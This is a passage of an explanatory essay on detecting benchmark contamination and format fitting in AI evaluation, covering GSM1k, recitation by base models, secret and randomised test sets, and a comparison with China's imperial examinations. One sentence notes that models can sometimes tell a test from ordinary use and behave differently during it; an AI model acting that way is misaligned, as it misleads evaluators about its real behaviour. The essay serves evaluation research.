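Some models scored up to 8% worse on GSM1k than on GSM8k. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families scored lower, while the leading models of the time hardly dropped, and some Claude models scored slightly higher. The models that dropped could still do arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, fell 6% but solved more than half of the new problems.

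The leading models may not have been trained on the old problems, or they may have learned arithmetic so well that memorizing those problems made no difference. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have kept the problems out of the training data for just one model.

Memorization also did not explain all the drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's exact text tended to lose more on GSM1k, but the correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd scored much lower on GSM1k even though it assigned GSM8K's text a fairly low probability. Its developers may have used training data that resembled GSM8K. Developers may also keep whichever version of a model scores best on the benchmark. New questions can expose some of this tuning as well as memorization.

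A new test like GSM1k cannot reveal skill at the format, because it was deliberately written to match GSM8K's style and form of answer. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models' 19-point lead on GSM8K vanished once older models had practised on similar problems. A model with such practice would probably have kept its advantage on GSM1k.

### How large a drop has to be

A score depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test. If a model scores *p*₁ on one set of *n* questions and *p*₂ on a separate set of the same size, the standard error of the difference is

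√( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* ).

Suppose a model scores 90% on 1,000 old questions and 84% on 1,000 new ones. The standard error of the difference is √(0.09/1000 + 0.1344/1000), or about 1.5 points, so the six-point drop is four standard errors. Luck would almost never produce it. With 100 questions in each set, the standard error is 4.7 points and the same drop is only 1.3 standard errors. Luck alone would produce a drop at least that large about one time in ten, so the result is only weak evidence of a real difference. An evaluator would need about 250 questions in each set for six points to equal two standard errors.

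Evaluators who test many models should require a score drop of more than two standard errors, since about one in 50 models with no real drop will appear to have one of at least two standard errors by chance.

A drop of four standard errors shows only that the new questions were harder for the model. To find out why, the evaluator needs a comparison model that has not seen the old questions. In this made-up example, every set again has 1,000 questions.

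| Model | Old questions | New questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected model | 90% | 84% | 6 points |
| Comparison model, if the new questions are harder | 88% | 84% | 4 points |
| Comparison model, if they are equally hard | 88% | 88% | None |

If the comparison model drops four points, the suspected model's extra loss is only two points. The standard error of that extra loss is about 2.2 points if all four scores vary independently, so there is no good evidence of memorising. If the comparison model does not drop, the extra loss is six points, or 2.9 standard errors, and the suspicion is well founded.

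Good comparison models are scarce. Zhang and colleagues used two that predated GSM8K. Both did about as well on the new questions as on GSM8K, but models that old solve few problems, so their scores have little room to drop. An equal drop across all models also doesn't prove that the new questions are harder, because every developer may have trained on the old ones.

### Rewritten questions

Editing old questions takes less work than writing new ones. An evaluator could change the earlier question about pens to "Pens cost 4 dollars for five. What do twenty cost?" A model that had memorized the answer 8 would get it wrong. A program can produce endless versions like this, but as Zhang and colleagues point out, they cover only a tiny part of the range of possible new problems. A model that has learned the one method these versions require will answer them all correctly.

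Editing questions has a statistical advantage, because the evaluator can compare each edited question with its original. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly but only 84 of the edited versions, losing eight it had got right and gaining two it had got wrong. If the edits made no difference, losses and gains should be about equal, and the standard error of their difference is √(8 + 2), or about 3.2. The drop of six is therefore 1.9 standard errors, compared with 1.3 if the two scores came from unrelated sets of 100 questions.

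Larger edits can show whether a model responds to the task it is given, which was also the purpose of cut-and-join topics. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a test in which evaluators altered the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks and updated the scoring programs to match. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash dropped from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68%. The researchers suggest that leading models are overfitted to familiar tasks. They may be right, but the altered tasks may simply be harder, and the test included no model known not to have seen the originals. The two drops differ by only 2.5 points, which could easily be due to chance with 89 tasks.

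### Models that recite the test

Evaluators can sometimes catch a model stating something it could only have learned from the test. The same researchers gave Kimi K3.1 Pro a task that asked for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and set no limits on the voices. When they asked the model to list its instructions, it included the four vocal ranges that the hidden scoring program checks. Harmony textbooks also give vocal ranges, so the model may have learned them there. But Kimi K3.1 Pro also stated apparent hidden rules in nine of 63 tasks while solving them normally, compared with one for its predecessor.

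The researchers found stronger evidence in base models, which have had general training but have not yet been trained for conversation. They showed each model a few solved examples and a question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write other questions from the same test, with the answers. It reproduced 80% of GSM8K and 96% of the HumanEval programming problems with their official solutions, including a misspelling of "example". DeepSeek's comparable model reproduced under 1% of GSM8K and 9% of HumanEval.

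To measure the effect of recitation, the researchers marked every recited question wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks dropped from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last among four models. The drop casts doubt on ERNIE's first place, but the adjustment is too harsh to measure its ability or justify ranking it last, since a model may be able to solve a problem it can also recite. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score dropped from 91% to 17%, but it had recited 80% of the questions and solved about 86% of the rest. On OpenBookQA, a science test, it solved about 97% of the questions it hadn't recited, almost the same as its score on the full test. Some of these remaining questions may also have leaked without the model reciting them word for word.

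Tests of recitation also need a baseline, because a few correct completions don't prove leakage. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), researchers had three leading models supply hidden answer options, as Ovcharov did, but for newly generated questions. The models succeeded much less often than on established benchmarks, but the researchers think patterns in some of the new questions helped them guess.

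### Questions newer than the model

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists another common check: comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data end. Competition problems and software faults come with dates, so evaluators don't have to write new questions. A sharp drop in scores at the cutoff suggests that the model had seen the older questions.

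Here too, the later questions may be harder. The best way to check is to compare the model with one that has a later cutoff. If one model's data end in January and another's in July, questions from the spring are new to the first and possibly familiar to the second. If only the first does worse on them, difficulty is an unlikely explanation. But developers do not always publish exact cutoffs, and a new question may closely resemble an old one. The comparison also cannot detect practice with the format, because a new multiple-choice test has the same format as the old one.

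Another sign of trouble is that models do better on a benchmark after its release than their scores on other benchmarks would predict. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes a cross-benchmark test for this inflation. The test can show that something specific to one benchmark has raised the scores, but it cannot distinguish contamination from practice at that benchmark's tasks.

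How much a leak helps also depends on the rest of the training. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) added a mathematics test to the training data of small models. A single copy was enough for the models to reach a lower error than the researchers projected for unlimited training on clean data. Further training on fresh text diluted the effect, and later training on other solved problems could overwrite what the models had memorised. Finding a question in the training data therefore doesn't prove that it raised the score. The largest of these models had 344 million parameters, far fewer than leading models have, so the size of these effects may be different in leading models.

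### Questions kept secret

Evaluators can also withhold the questions. Zhang and colleagues did not publish GSM1k at first, and promised to release it by June 2025 or once three unrelated open models had reached 95%, whichever came first. But to test commercial models, they had to send the questions to the companies that run them. They thought companies typically do not train on such data, but kept a few finished questions out of the benchmark in case they were wrong.

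Keeping a test secret makes it harder to memorise, but also makes its faults harder to find. In the audit reported in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), human reviewers and supervised AI agents had to see SWE-Bench Pro's tasks to find the broken ones. A developer who receives only a score from a secret test cannot check the test this way.

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) wants every leaderboard to publish an audit trail that includes the results of leakage checks, any unstated requirements that the tests assume, and a second score on a cleaner subset. Evaluators who keep their questions secret could still publish most of this, perhaps after letting an outside auditor see the questions.

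Keeping test questions secret does not stop format skill from raising scores if developers know what form the answers take. Models can also sometimes distinguish a test from ordinary use, and if they behave differently during the test, the results will be misleading even if the questions are secret.

### Changing the format at the last moment

An evaluator has to change the format, ideally without warning, to catch format fitting. A developer who knows that next month's answers must be in words instead of letters can train the model on that format, so the evaluator should reveal the format only with the question or choose one of several formats at random.

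Changing the questions and the format separately, then together, helps evaluators detect format-driven scores. Suppose two models can each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions without having memorised them. Both have memorised the correct letters for another eight, and one has also memorised the wording of those answers. Both guess at random on the rest. If writing an answer is no harder than recognising it, their expected scores are as follows.

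| Questions | Answer format | Stored letters only | Stored letters and wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Letters | 91 | 91 |
| New | Letters | 85 | 85 |
| Old | Words | 80 | 88 |
| New | Words | 80 | 80 |

Both models still get five answers right by luck if only the questions change, and the second model still gets eight right from memory if only the format changes. Only the last row gives the correct figure of 80 for both. Writing an answer is often harder than choosing one, so the evaluator again needs a comparison model to show how much of the drop comes from the extra difficulty. For further evidence of what the options give away, the evaluator can show a model the options without the question, as Balepur and colleagues did.

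Evaluators can also rescore the same responses in a different way. The program that scored GSM1k took the last number in a response as the answer, so it could mark a correct solution wrong if another number came after the answer. Zhang and colleagues had people extract the badly formatted answers for some of the models, and the main findings hardly changed. Rescoring can reveal ability that the format had hidden, but it cannot show that a model would have failed in another format.

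### Easy questions, sixteen times over

Song and colleagues found that models sometimes change their answers even when the question stays the same. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested this in November with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants.

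The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also counted how often a model passed a whole family of four questions, which required answering all four correctly in each of four attempts, or 16 correct answers in all. On this measure the five averaged 86%. Visual errors made up 73% of the wrong answers.

A stricter rule lowers the score by itself, so the lower figure does not show that the variants confused the models. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors had been scattered at random, it would have passed only about 70% of the families (0.978¹⁶). It passed 92.4%, so its errors were concentrated in a few families.

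People might not do very well under this rule either. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the leading models. The researchers also chose original questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once, so the results are weak evidence of how often models fail on easy questions in general. Memorised answers probably don't explain the high scores, since the researchers wrote new questions and, according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, keep 432 of them private.

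A model that fails a family of questions might miss each question once in four attempts, or it might always answer three of them correctly and always miss the fourth. Only the second pattern suggests that the model depends on some detail of wording or layout, though the fourth question might simply be harder. The five leading models solved every family at least once in four attempts, which suggests that they had the ability but applied it unevenly.

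Format-driven scores are easier to detect when evaluators count the results of repeated attempts at each question. *EarthRecord* (2026), a benchmark on land changes seen from satellites, does this for 226 questions, with three attempts at each.

| Model | Right every time | Right once or twice | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 193 | 13 | 20 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 42 | 100 | 84 |

GPT-6 Luna's average score was about 40%, but it answered fewer than one in five questions correctly every time. This gap shows that the model was inconsistent, and it would look the same whether or not the model had practised the format.

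To detect format fitting, an evaluator should repeat each question several times in each format, because a single attempt cannot distinguish dependence on the format from ordinary inconsistency. A model that is right nine times out of ten both with letters and in words is slightly inconsistent but does not depend on the format. Tested only once in each format, it could still get the letter right and the words wrong, which is the same result as a model that is always right with letters and never in words.

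### An evaluator who draws lots

Even a fair test influences what developers work on. Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Evaluation*, analyse this as a game between a developer, who chooses what to improve, and an evaluator, who chooses what to test. The developer improves only the abilities it expects to raise its model's score, but these improvements are real and involve no memorisation.

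A task *f* can be a single question or a whole benchmark. If *f*(*θ*) is the score of model *θ* on that task and *μ*(*f*) is how much the task matters to society, the model's value to society is

*u*(*θ*) = Σ *μ*(*f*) · *f*(*θ*).

The evaluator wants the model to perform as well as possible on the tasks that matter, but knows only some of them. The developer may know others, but cares only about the published score. The evaluator first announces how it will choose and score tasks. The developer then chooses a model, and the evaluator draws the tasks and publishes the score.

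If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no reason to improve anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that for any incomplete list, some set of missing tasks and social priorities makes the outcome worse than it could have been. This is a worst case, and a fixed list might work well enough if the skills it tests are also useful for the missing tasks.

Now suppose that the evaluator keeps its list secret and draws one task from it at random. The developer will aim for a high average over all the tasks it thinks might come up. If it expects each task with probability *π*(*f*), the loss to society is at most

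4*B* · TV(*μ*, *π*),

where *B* is the widest range of possible scores on any one task, and TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between *μ* and *π*.

For example, three skills might matter equally, but the evaluator can test only two. If the list of tested skills is published, the developer ignores the third. If it is secret, the developer might put the skills' chances of being tested at 40%, 40% and 20%, which gives it a reason to work on all three. The distance from equal weights is about 0.13, so the loss is at most 0.53*B*. The loss can never exceed *B*, so the formula is informative only when the distance is below 0.25. The evaluator also benefits here because the developer mistakenly believes the third skill might be tested.

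The developer can discover that mistake if the evaluator keeps testing. If the evaluator draws *k* tasks in each round, and scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of *σ*, luck in the draw gives the published score a standard deviation of about *σ*/√*k*. A larger *k* therefore makes the leaderboard steadier, but after *t* rounds the developer has seen *kt* tasks. In the researchers' model, the developer starts with an accurate idea of what matters and then gives past tests a weight of *kt*/(*kt* + *N*), where *N* is the number of tasks that exist. The following figures assume 400 tasks, ten rounds and a *σ* of 20 points.

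| Tasks drawn per round | Noise in each score | Weight on past tests after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 2% |
| 4 | 10 points | 9% |
| 32 | 3.5 points | 44% |

The evaluator can counter this by regularly adding tasks in areas it has neglected, for example after users complain about failures there. If it replaces a share *ρ* of the test's weight in each round, old observations go out of date and the developer can no longer learn the full list. Society's loss then stops growing, though it may not vanish. In the proof, the remaining term disappears only if the corrections are very broad and all tasks matter equally.

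Truong and colleagues also derive a formula for the best number of tasks per round,

*k* = *σρN* / (√(*ρN*) − *σ*).

With 400 tasks, a *σ* of 0.2 and a tenth of the weight replaced each round, the formula gives 1.3 tasks per round. A leaderboard that drew one task per round could hardly rank models. The result is so low because the formula adds the squared noise directly to a bound on the loss from leakage, as if one unit of each did equal harm. An evaluator who needs to separate similar models should draw many more tasks and accept more leakage.

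To test the theory, the researchers inferred eight underlying skills from 48 models' results on 13,542 MMLU-Pro questions, then simulated a developer dividing a fixed budget among those skills. The evaluator's tasks covered only four of them. When the evaluator published its list of tasks, the value to society stayed well below the best possible, however long the list was. When it drew tasks secretly at random, a developer that knew of all eight skills and had enough tasks to practise on came close to the best possible value. Over 200 rounds, the loss kept growing if the evaluator never corrected its list, and grew faster when it drew more tasks. If the evaluator made corrections, the loss rose and then declined.

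The MMLU-Pro data made the pattern of skills realistic, but the simulated developer behaved as the theory assumes. The experiment therefore supports the mathematics more than it supports the claim that real companies would respond to secrecy by working more broadly. Their response would depend on what they believe the evaluator might test. Corrections may also be slow in practice. HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years.

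Drawing tasks at random would do little to counter format practice if every task had the same form. A developer that cannot predict the subject but knows the answer will be a letter still gains by practising that format, so the evaluator would have to draw the answer format at random too.

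## Whether the historical comparison holds for AI systems

If evaluators did draw the answer format at random, the history of the examinations suggests that developers would find something else to practise. In *Chronic consequences of high-stakes testing?* (2006), the educational psychologists Hoi Suen and Lan Yu argue that any high-stakes test is likely to make people memorise model essays, concentrate on test technique and cheat. The imperial examinations had these problems throughout their history, and when officials suppressed one, it came back in a new form. The reforms described earlier fit this pattern. Publishers responded to awkward topics with a collection of thirty thousand essays, and to questions on research with manuals of research.

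Suen and Yu had university entrance and school-leaving examinations in mind, where the test-takers are people. Their evidence also comes from a single examination system, though it spans thirteen centuries.

Hardly anyone seems to have compared the imperial examinations with AI benchmarks directly. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*. They call benchmarks "institutionalized examination and selection devices", and distinguish a model's "exam-oriented competence", its ability to answer correctly under a fixed format and marking rule, from its ability to handle tasks it has never seen. But their examples are all modern. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) also makes a modern comparison, with the SAT and GRE, two American admission tests.

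### Four conditions

Suen and Yu's argument carries over to AI systems only if a lot depends on the result, the format is predictable, the scorer rewards form, and preparing for the test takes less effort than becoming competent.

Benchmark scores influence procurement, investment and governance decisions, according to Song, Yan and colleagues, but a Chinese examination candidate had more at stake. Yasheng Huang, an economist who grew up in China, argues in *The exam that broke society* (2023) that the examinations crowded out every other way to rise in society. A developer with a mediocre score can still let customers try its model and judge for themselves, an option that a would-be magistrate did not have.

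Benchmark formats are usually predictable too. No benchmark has lasted nearly as long as the eight-legged essay, which was used for four centuries, but evaluators reuse the four-option question in one benchmark after another. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told The Markup, in *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024), that popular benchmarks are hard to abandon because people want to compare new models with old ones.

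Whether form earns marks depends on the scorer. Visitors to Chatbot Arena favour long, well-organised responses, much as an examiner might favour a good cadence. A program that marks multiple-choice answers by comparing letters does not reward style, though a model may be able to infer the answer from the options. Programs that check mathematical proofs require a stricter form than any Qing examiner did, but they reject a wrong proof however polished it is. A rigid format therefore does little harm when the scorer can check all of the substance.

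Preparing for multiple-choice tests certainly takes little effort. Besides the experiments with equal practice, *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) cites one in which practice data raised scores by more than ten points on tests such as MMLU but did not raise them on TriviaQA, a quiz without answer options. Nobody has found a similar shortcut to completing a freelance project for a paying client or solving an open problem in mathematics.

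The historical comparison is strong for well-known multiple-choice benchmarks, which meet all four conditions to some degree. It is weak for evaluations based on checked proofs or paid work, so applying it to AI evaluation as a whole overstates it.

### How a useless test can select able people

Gu Yanwu thought that a test of memorised essays could not find good officials. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence published a model of signalling in which such a test could work even if the essays were useless, as long as able people found them easier to prepare.

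Suppose the court cannot tell able men from less able ones, and preparation teaches nothing an official needs. A degree is worth 60 units to either kind of man. The burden of preparing, in time and misery, is 30 units for an able man and 80 for a less able one, because he learns more slowly. For simplicity, assume anyone who prepares passes.

| | Able man | Less able man |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the degree | 60 | 60 |
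| Cost of preparing | 30 | 80 |
| Gain from preparing | 30 | −20 |
| Gain if printed essays halve the cost | 45 | 20 |

At the original costs, only able men prepare, so the court can safely appoint anyone who passes. In general, the test separates the two groups if the degree is worth more than the able man's cost of preparing but less than the less able man's. Once printed model essays halve the costs to 15 and 40, everyone prepares, and the court can no longer use the degree to tell the groups apart. The court can restore the original costs by demanding twice as much of candidates. Elman writes that the Qing required all five classics partly to make the examinations harder for the growing number of candidates, which is the same remedy as in the model.

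Huang similarly argues that Confucian texts were chosen because there was so much to learn, and he compares them to the obscure vocabulary on the SAT. In an online library of early Chinese texts, he counted 11,184 Confucian paragraphs and 1,783 from the Legalists, the next-largest school. This shows that there was enough Confucian material to screen candidates, but not that the men who learned it fastest governed best.

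The model fails if the cost of preparing depends on a candidate's wealth. With good tutors, a rich but less able man might prepare at a cost of 50 units and sit the examination. A poor but able man who had to give up 40 units of wages would face a total cost of 70 and not sit it. The evidence is mixed. Elman finds hardly any peasants or artisans among the higher graduates. But in an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, *Autocracy and Stagnation*, Huang says that he and Clair Yang found no effect of family background on scores in the two anonymous rounds. Both findings can be right, because scores exist only for men who sat the examination, and money probably mattered most for whether a man could afford to sit it at all.

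### When the developer pays for the practice

Signalling fails for AI models because format practice costs the developer of a weak model no more than the developer of a strong one. If a high score is worth 60 units to both developers and practice costs each of them one unit, both will buy it, so nobody can judge a model's quality from whether it has practised.

Practice also reveals less about a model's traits than about a person's. A man who had memorised a thousand essays had shown patience and a good memory, both of which he took into office, but a model's exposure to 100,000 practice questions shows only that its developer trained it on them. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* makes the related point that the bar exam supports conclusions about a human lawyer that it does not support about a model.

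A score can still be informative if it measures knowledge directly. After equal practice, models trained with more computation tended to score higher on MMLU. The court in Spence's model could use a test of useless skills, but an evaluator who relies on direct measurement needs a valid test.

A benchmark built on the imperial examinations suggests that models now have little difficulty with the old essay form. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 400 questions that historians had written about the examinations. Most asked for definitions, facts or historical arguments. About 40 asked for an essay in period style, sometimes an eight-legged one. One task was to write as a candidate of the Qianlong reign on a line from the *Mencius*, in no more than 700 words and without using any taboo character.

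Qwen3-Max scored 87 out of 100 on the essays but only 18 on the other questions, where no model scored above 28. The difference is clearer in the results for individual marking criteria.

| Model | Classical writing | Period conventions | Organising facts | Reasoning from evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 91% | 15% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 87% | 26% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 87% | 11% | 15% |
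| Llama 4 Scout | 100% | 60% | 3% | 2% |

Llama 4 Scout answered almost none of the researchers' history questions correctly, yet it met every criterion for classical writing. A Qing examiner could at least infer years of study from a correct classical style, but someone evaluating an AI model can infer very little from it.

The contrast is less dramatic than it looks, because the two kinds of question had different marking schemes and the scores of 87 and 18 are not on the same scale. Only about two of the criteria for each essay concerned classical writing, and the rest concerned period conventions, so a high score does not mean that a Qing examiner would have admired the essay. The history questions were also very demanding. The best models did about as well as historians on historical arguments, and fell far behind on definitions and facts only when the historians could consult books.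 The marker was DeepSeek-R1, an AI model that was also one of the 18 models being marked. Its marks had a correlation of 0.77 with those of historians. All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may know more of the history.

### What the court gained apart from measurement

The court could tolerate poor measurement because it also wanted other things from the examinations. Elman describes them more as a common training programme for the elite than as a way to keep others out. Candidates all over the empire learned the same classical language, memorised the same canon and wrote in the same style, and in the process absorbed a view of government in which an educated man served the ruling family. Memorising essays served this purpose, because a man who could recite a hundred orthodox essays had learned what the court wanted him to believe, even if he did not believe it.

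The regional quotas also show that the court wanted more than the best papers. Southern candidates did better, so in 1425 officials fixed the ratio of southerners to northerners among the highest graduates at 60 to 40. A year later they changed it to 55% for the south, 35% for the north and 10% for a new central region. If the court had cared only about picking the ablest men, it would have had no reason to set quotas, unless it thought the papers unfairly favoured the south.

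Elman also argues that the candidates who failed were useful, because they became teachers, doctors, notaries and novelists and spread classical learning well beyond the civil service. Emperors worried, with good reason, that some would become rebels instead. Hong Xiuquan, who led the Taiping rebellion, had failed the examinations repeatedly.

Huang agrees that the system strengthened the state but deplores the result. In his view, it drew the most capable men into government and left commerce, religion and independent scholarship short of talent. He told ChinaTalk that coups became rarer after the examinations began. When the Wanli emperor stopped attending to his duties, for example, nobody tried to overthrow him. He also said that ministers who quarrelled with the emperor usually resigned, whereas earlier ones had often been executed.

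Much else changed in China over those centuries, so it is hard to know how much of this the examinations caused. Huang also accepts that the inventive Song dynasty is a problem for his claim that the examinations held back technology. Still, he and Elman disagree mainly about whether the system was good for China, and both think it served the throne. The end of the system is some further evidence that it did. Elman thinks dismantling it so quickly helped bring down the dynasty, which fell six years after the last reform. Yang Nianqun argues that abolition destroyed the local gentry, who had linked the villages to the state.

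Some effects may have lasted even longer. Huang cites a 2020 study in which places with twice as many successful candidates per head during the Ming and Qing dynasties had 6.9% more years of schooling in 2010. HKU Business School's *Beyond the Butterfly Effect* describes research linking local examination success to present-day economic development.

Benchmarks also have side benefits. *Benchmarking is Broken* says they speed up research because everyone works towards the same target. Song, Yan and colleagues point out that many applications need answers in a fixed format, so a model trained on one may be more useful. But these benefits go mainly to researchers and software developers. A hospital that chooses a model by its score on a medical benchmark needs that score to be accurate. The dynasty both set the test and received the loyalty, so it had much less reason to mind if the test ranked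 candidates poorly.

### One paper or a hundred

Imperial examiners could not test the same candidate twice under controlled conditions. According to Huang, Gui Youguang failed the provincial examination six times before passing it in 1540, at 34, and became a palace graduate only in 1565, at 59. But each time he faced new topics and had studied more since his last attempt. Because his papers were anonymous, examiners also could not compare them with his earlier ones.

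The biggest advantage AI evaluators have over the Chinese examiners is that they can change one word of a question and have a model start afresh, to see whether it follows the new meaning or reproduces its old answer. No examiner could have done this with Wang Ao by changing his topic to "When the people have too little". AI evaluators still need to choose the right comparison.

An experiment by Song, Yan and colleagues illustrates both the advantage and the difficulty. They had one copy of a model relay each of 100 multiple-choice questions as fully as possible to a second copy, which answered it. They then replaced the first copy with one to nine copies that each deleted part of the question, reworded it and added irrelevant material. The answering copy received only these damaged versions. They reasoned that if a model had not seen the questions in training, the damage should not improve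 its score.

With one damaged version, the 12 models together lost 150 correct answers and gained 112, a net loss of about three percentage points. With nine, they lost 116 and gained 180, a net gain of about five points. Ten of the 12 models beat their original score when they received eight damaged versions. The researchers think that the fragments together helped the models recall questions from their training data.

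A simpler explanation is that nine damaged versions may together contain nearly the whole question, since what one copy deletes, another probably keeps. They also give the answering model nine wordings to work from instead of the original test's one. Because the experiment changed both the damage and the number of versions, nine faithful versions would have been a fairer comparison. A set of newly written questions would have shown whether memory was involved at all. Luck also matters, because even if the damage made no difference, about half of the models would beat their original score by chance, and a model that was unlucky in the original test would tend to beat it in all nine comparisons.

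AI evaluators are worse off than the Chinese examiners in one respect, because a model can memorise far more than a person can. Yang Jisheng's thousand essays were close to the human limit, and nobody could have learned the thirty thousand in the small-topic collection. Once examiners set enough different topics, a candidate would have found it easier to learn to write than to memorise more essays. A model can store whole benchmarks, as ERNIE did with nearly all of the HumanEval programming problems, so an evaluator who only adds more published questions may never reach the point where memorising stops being worthwhile.
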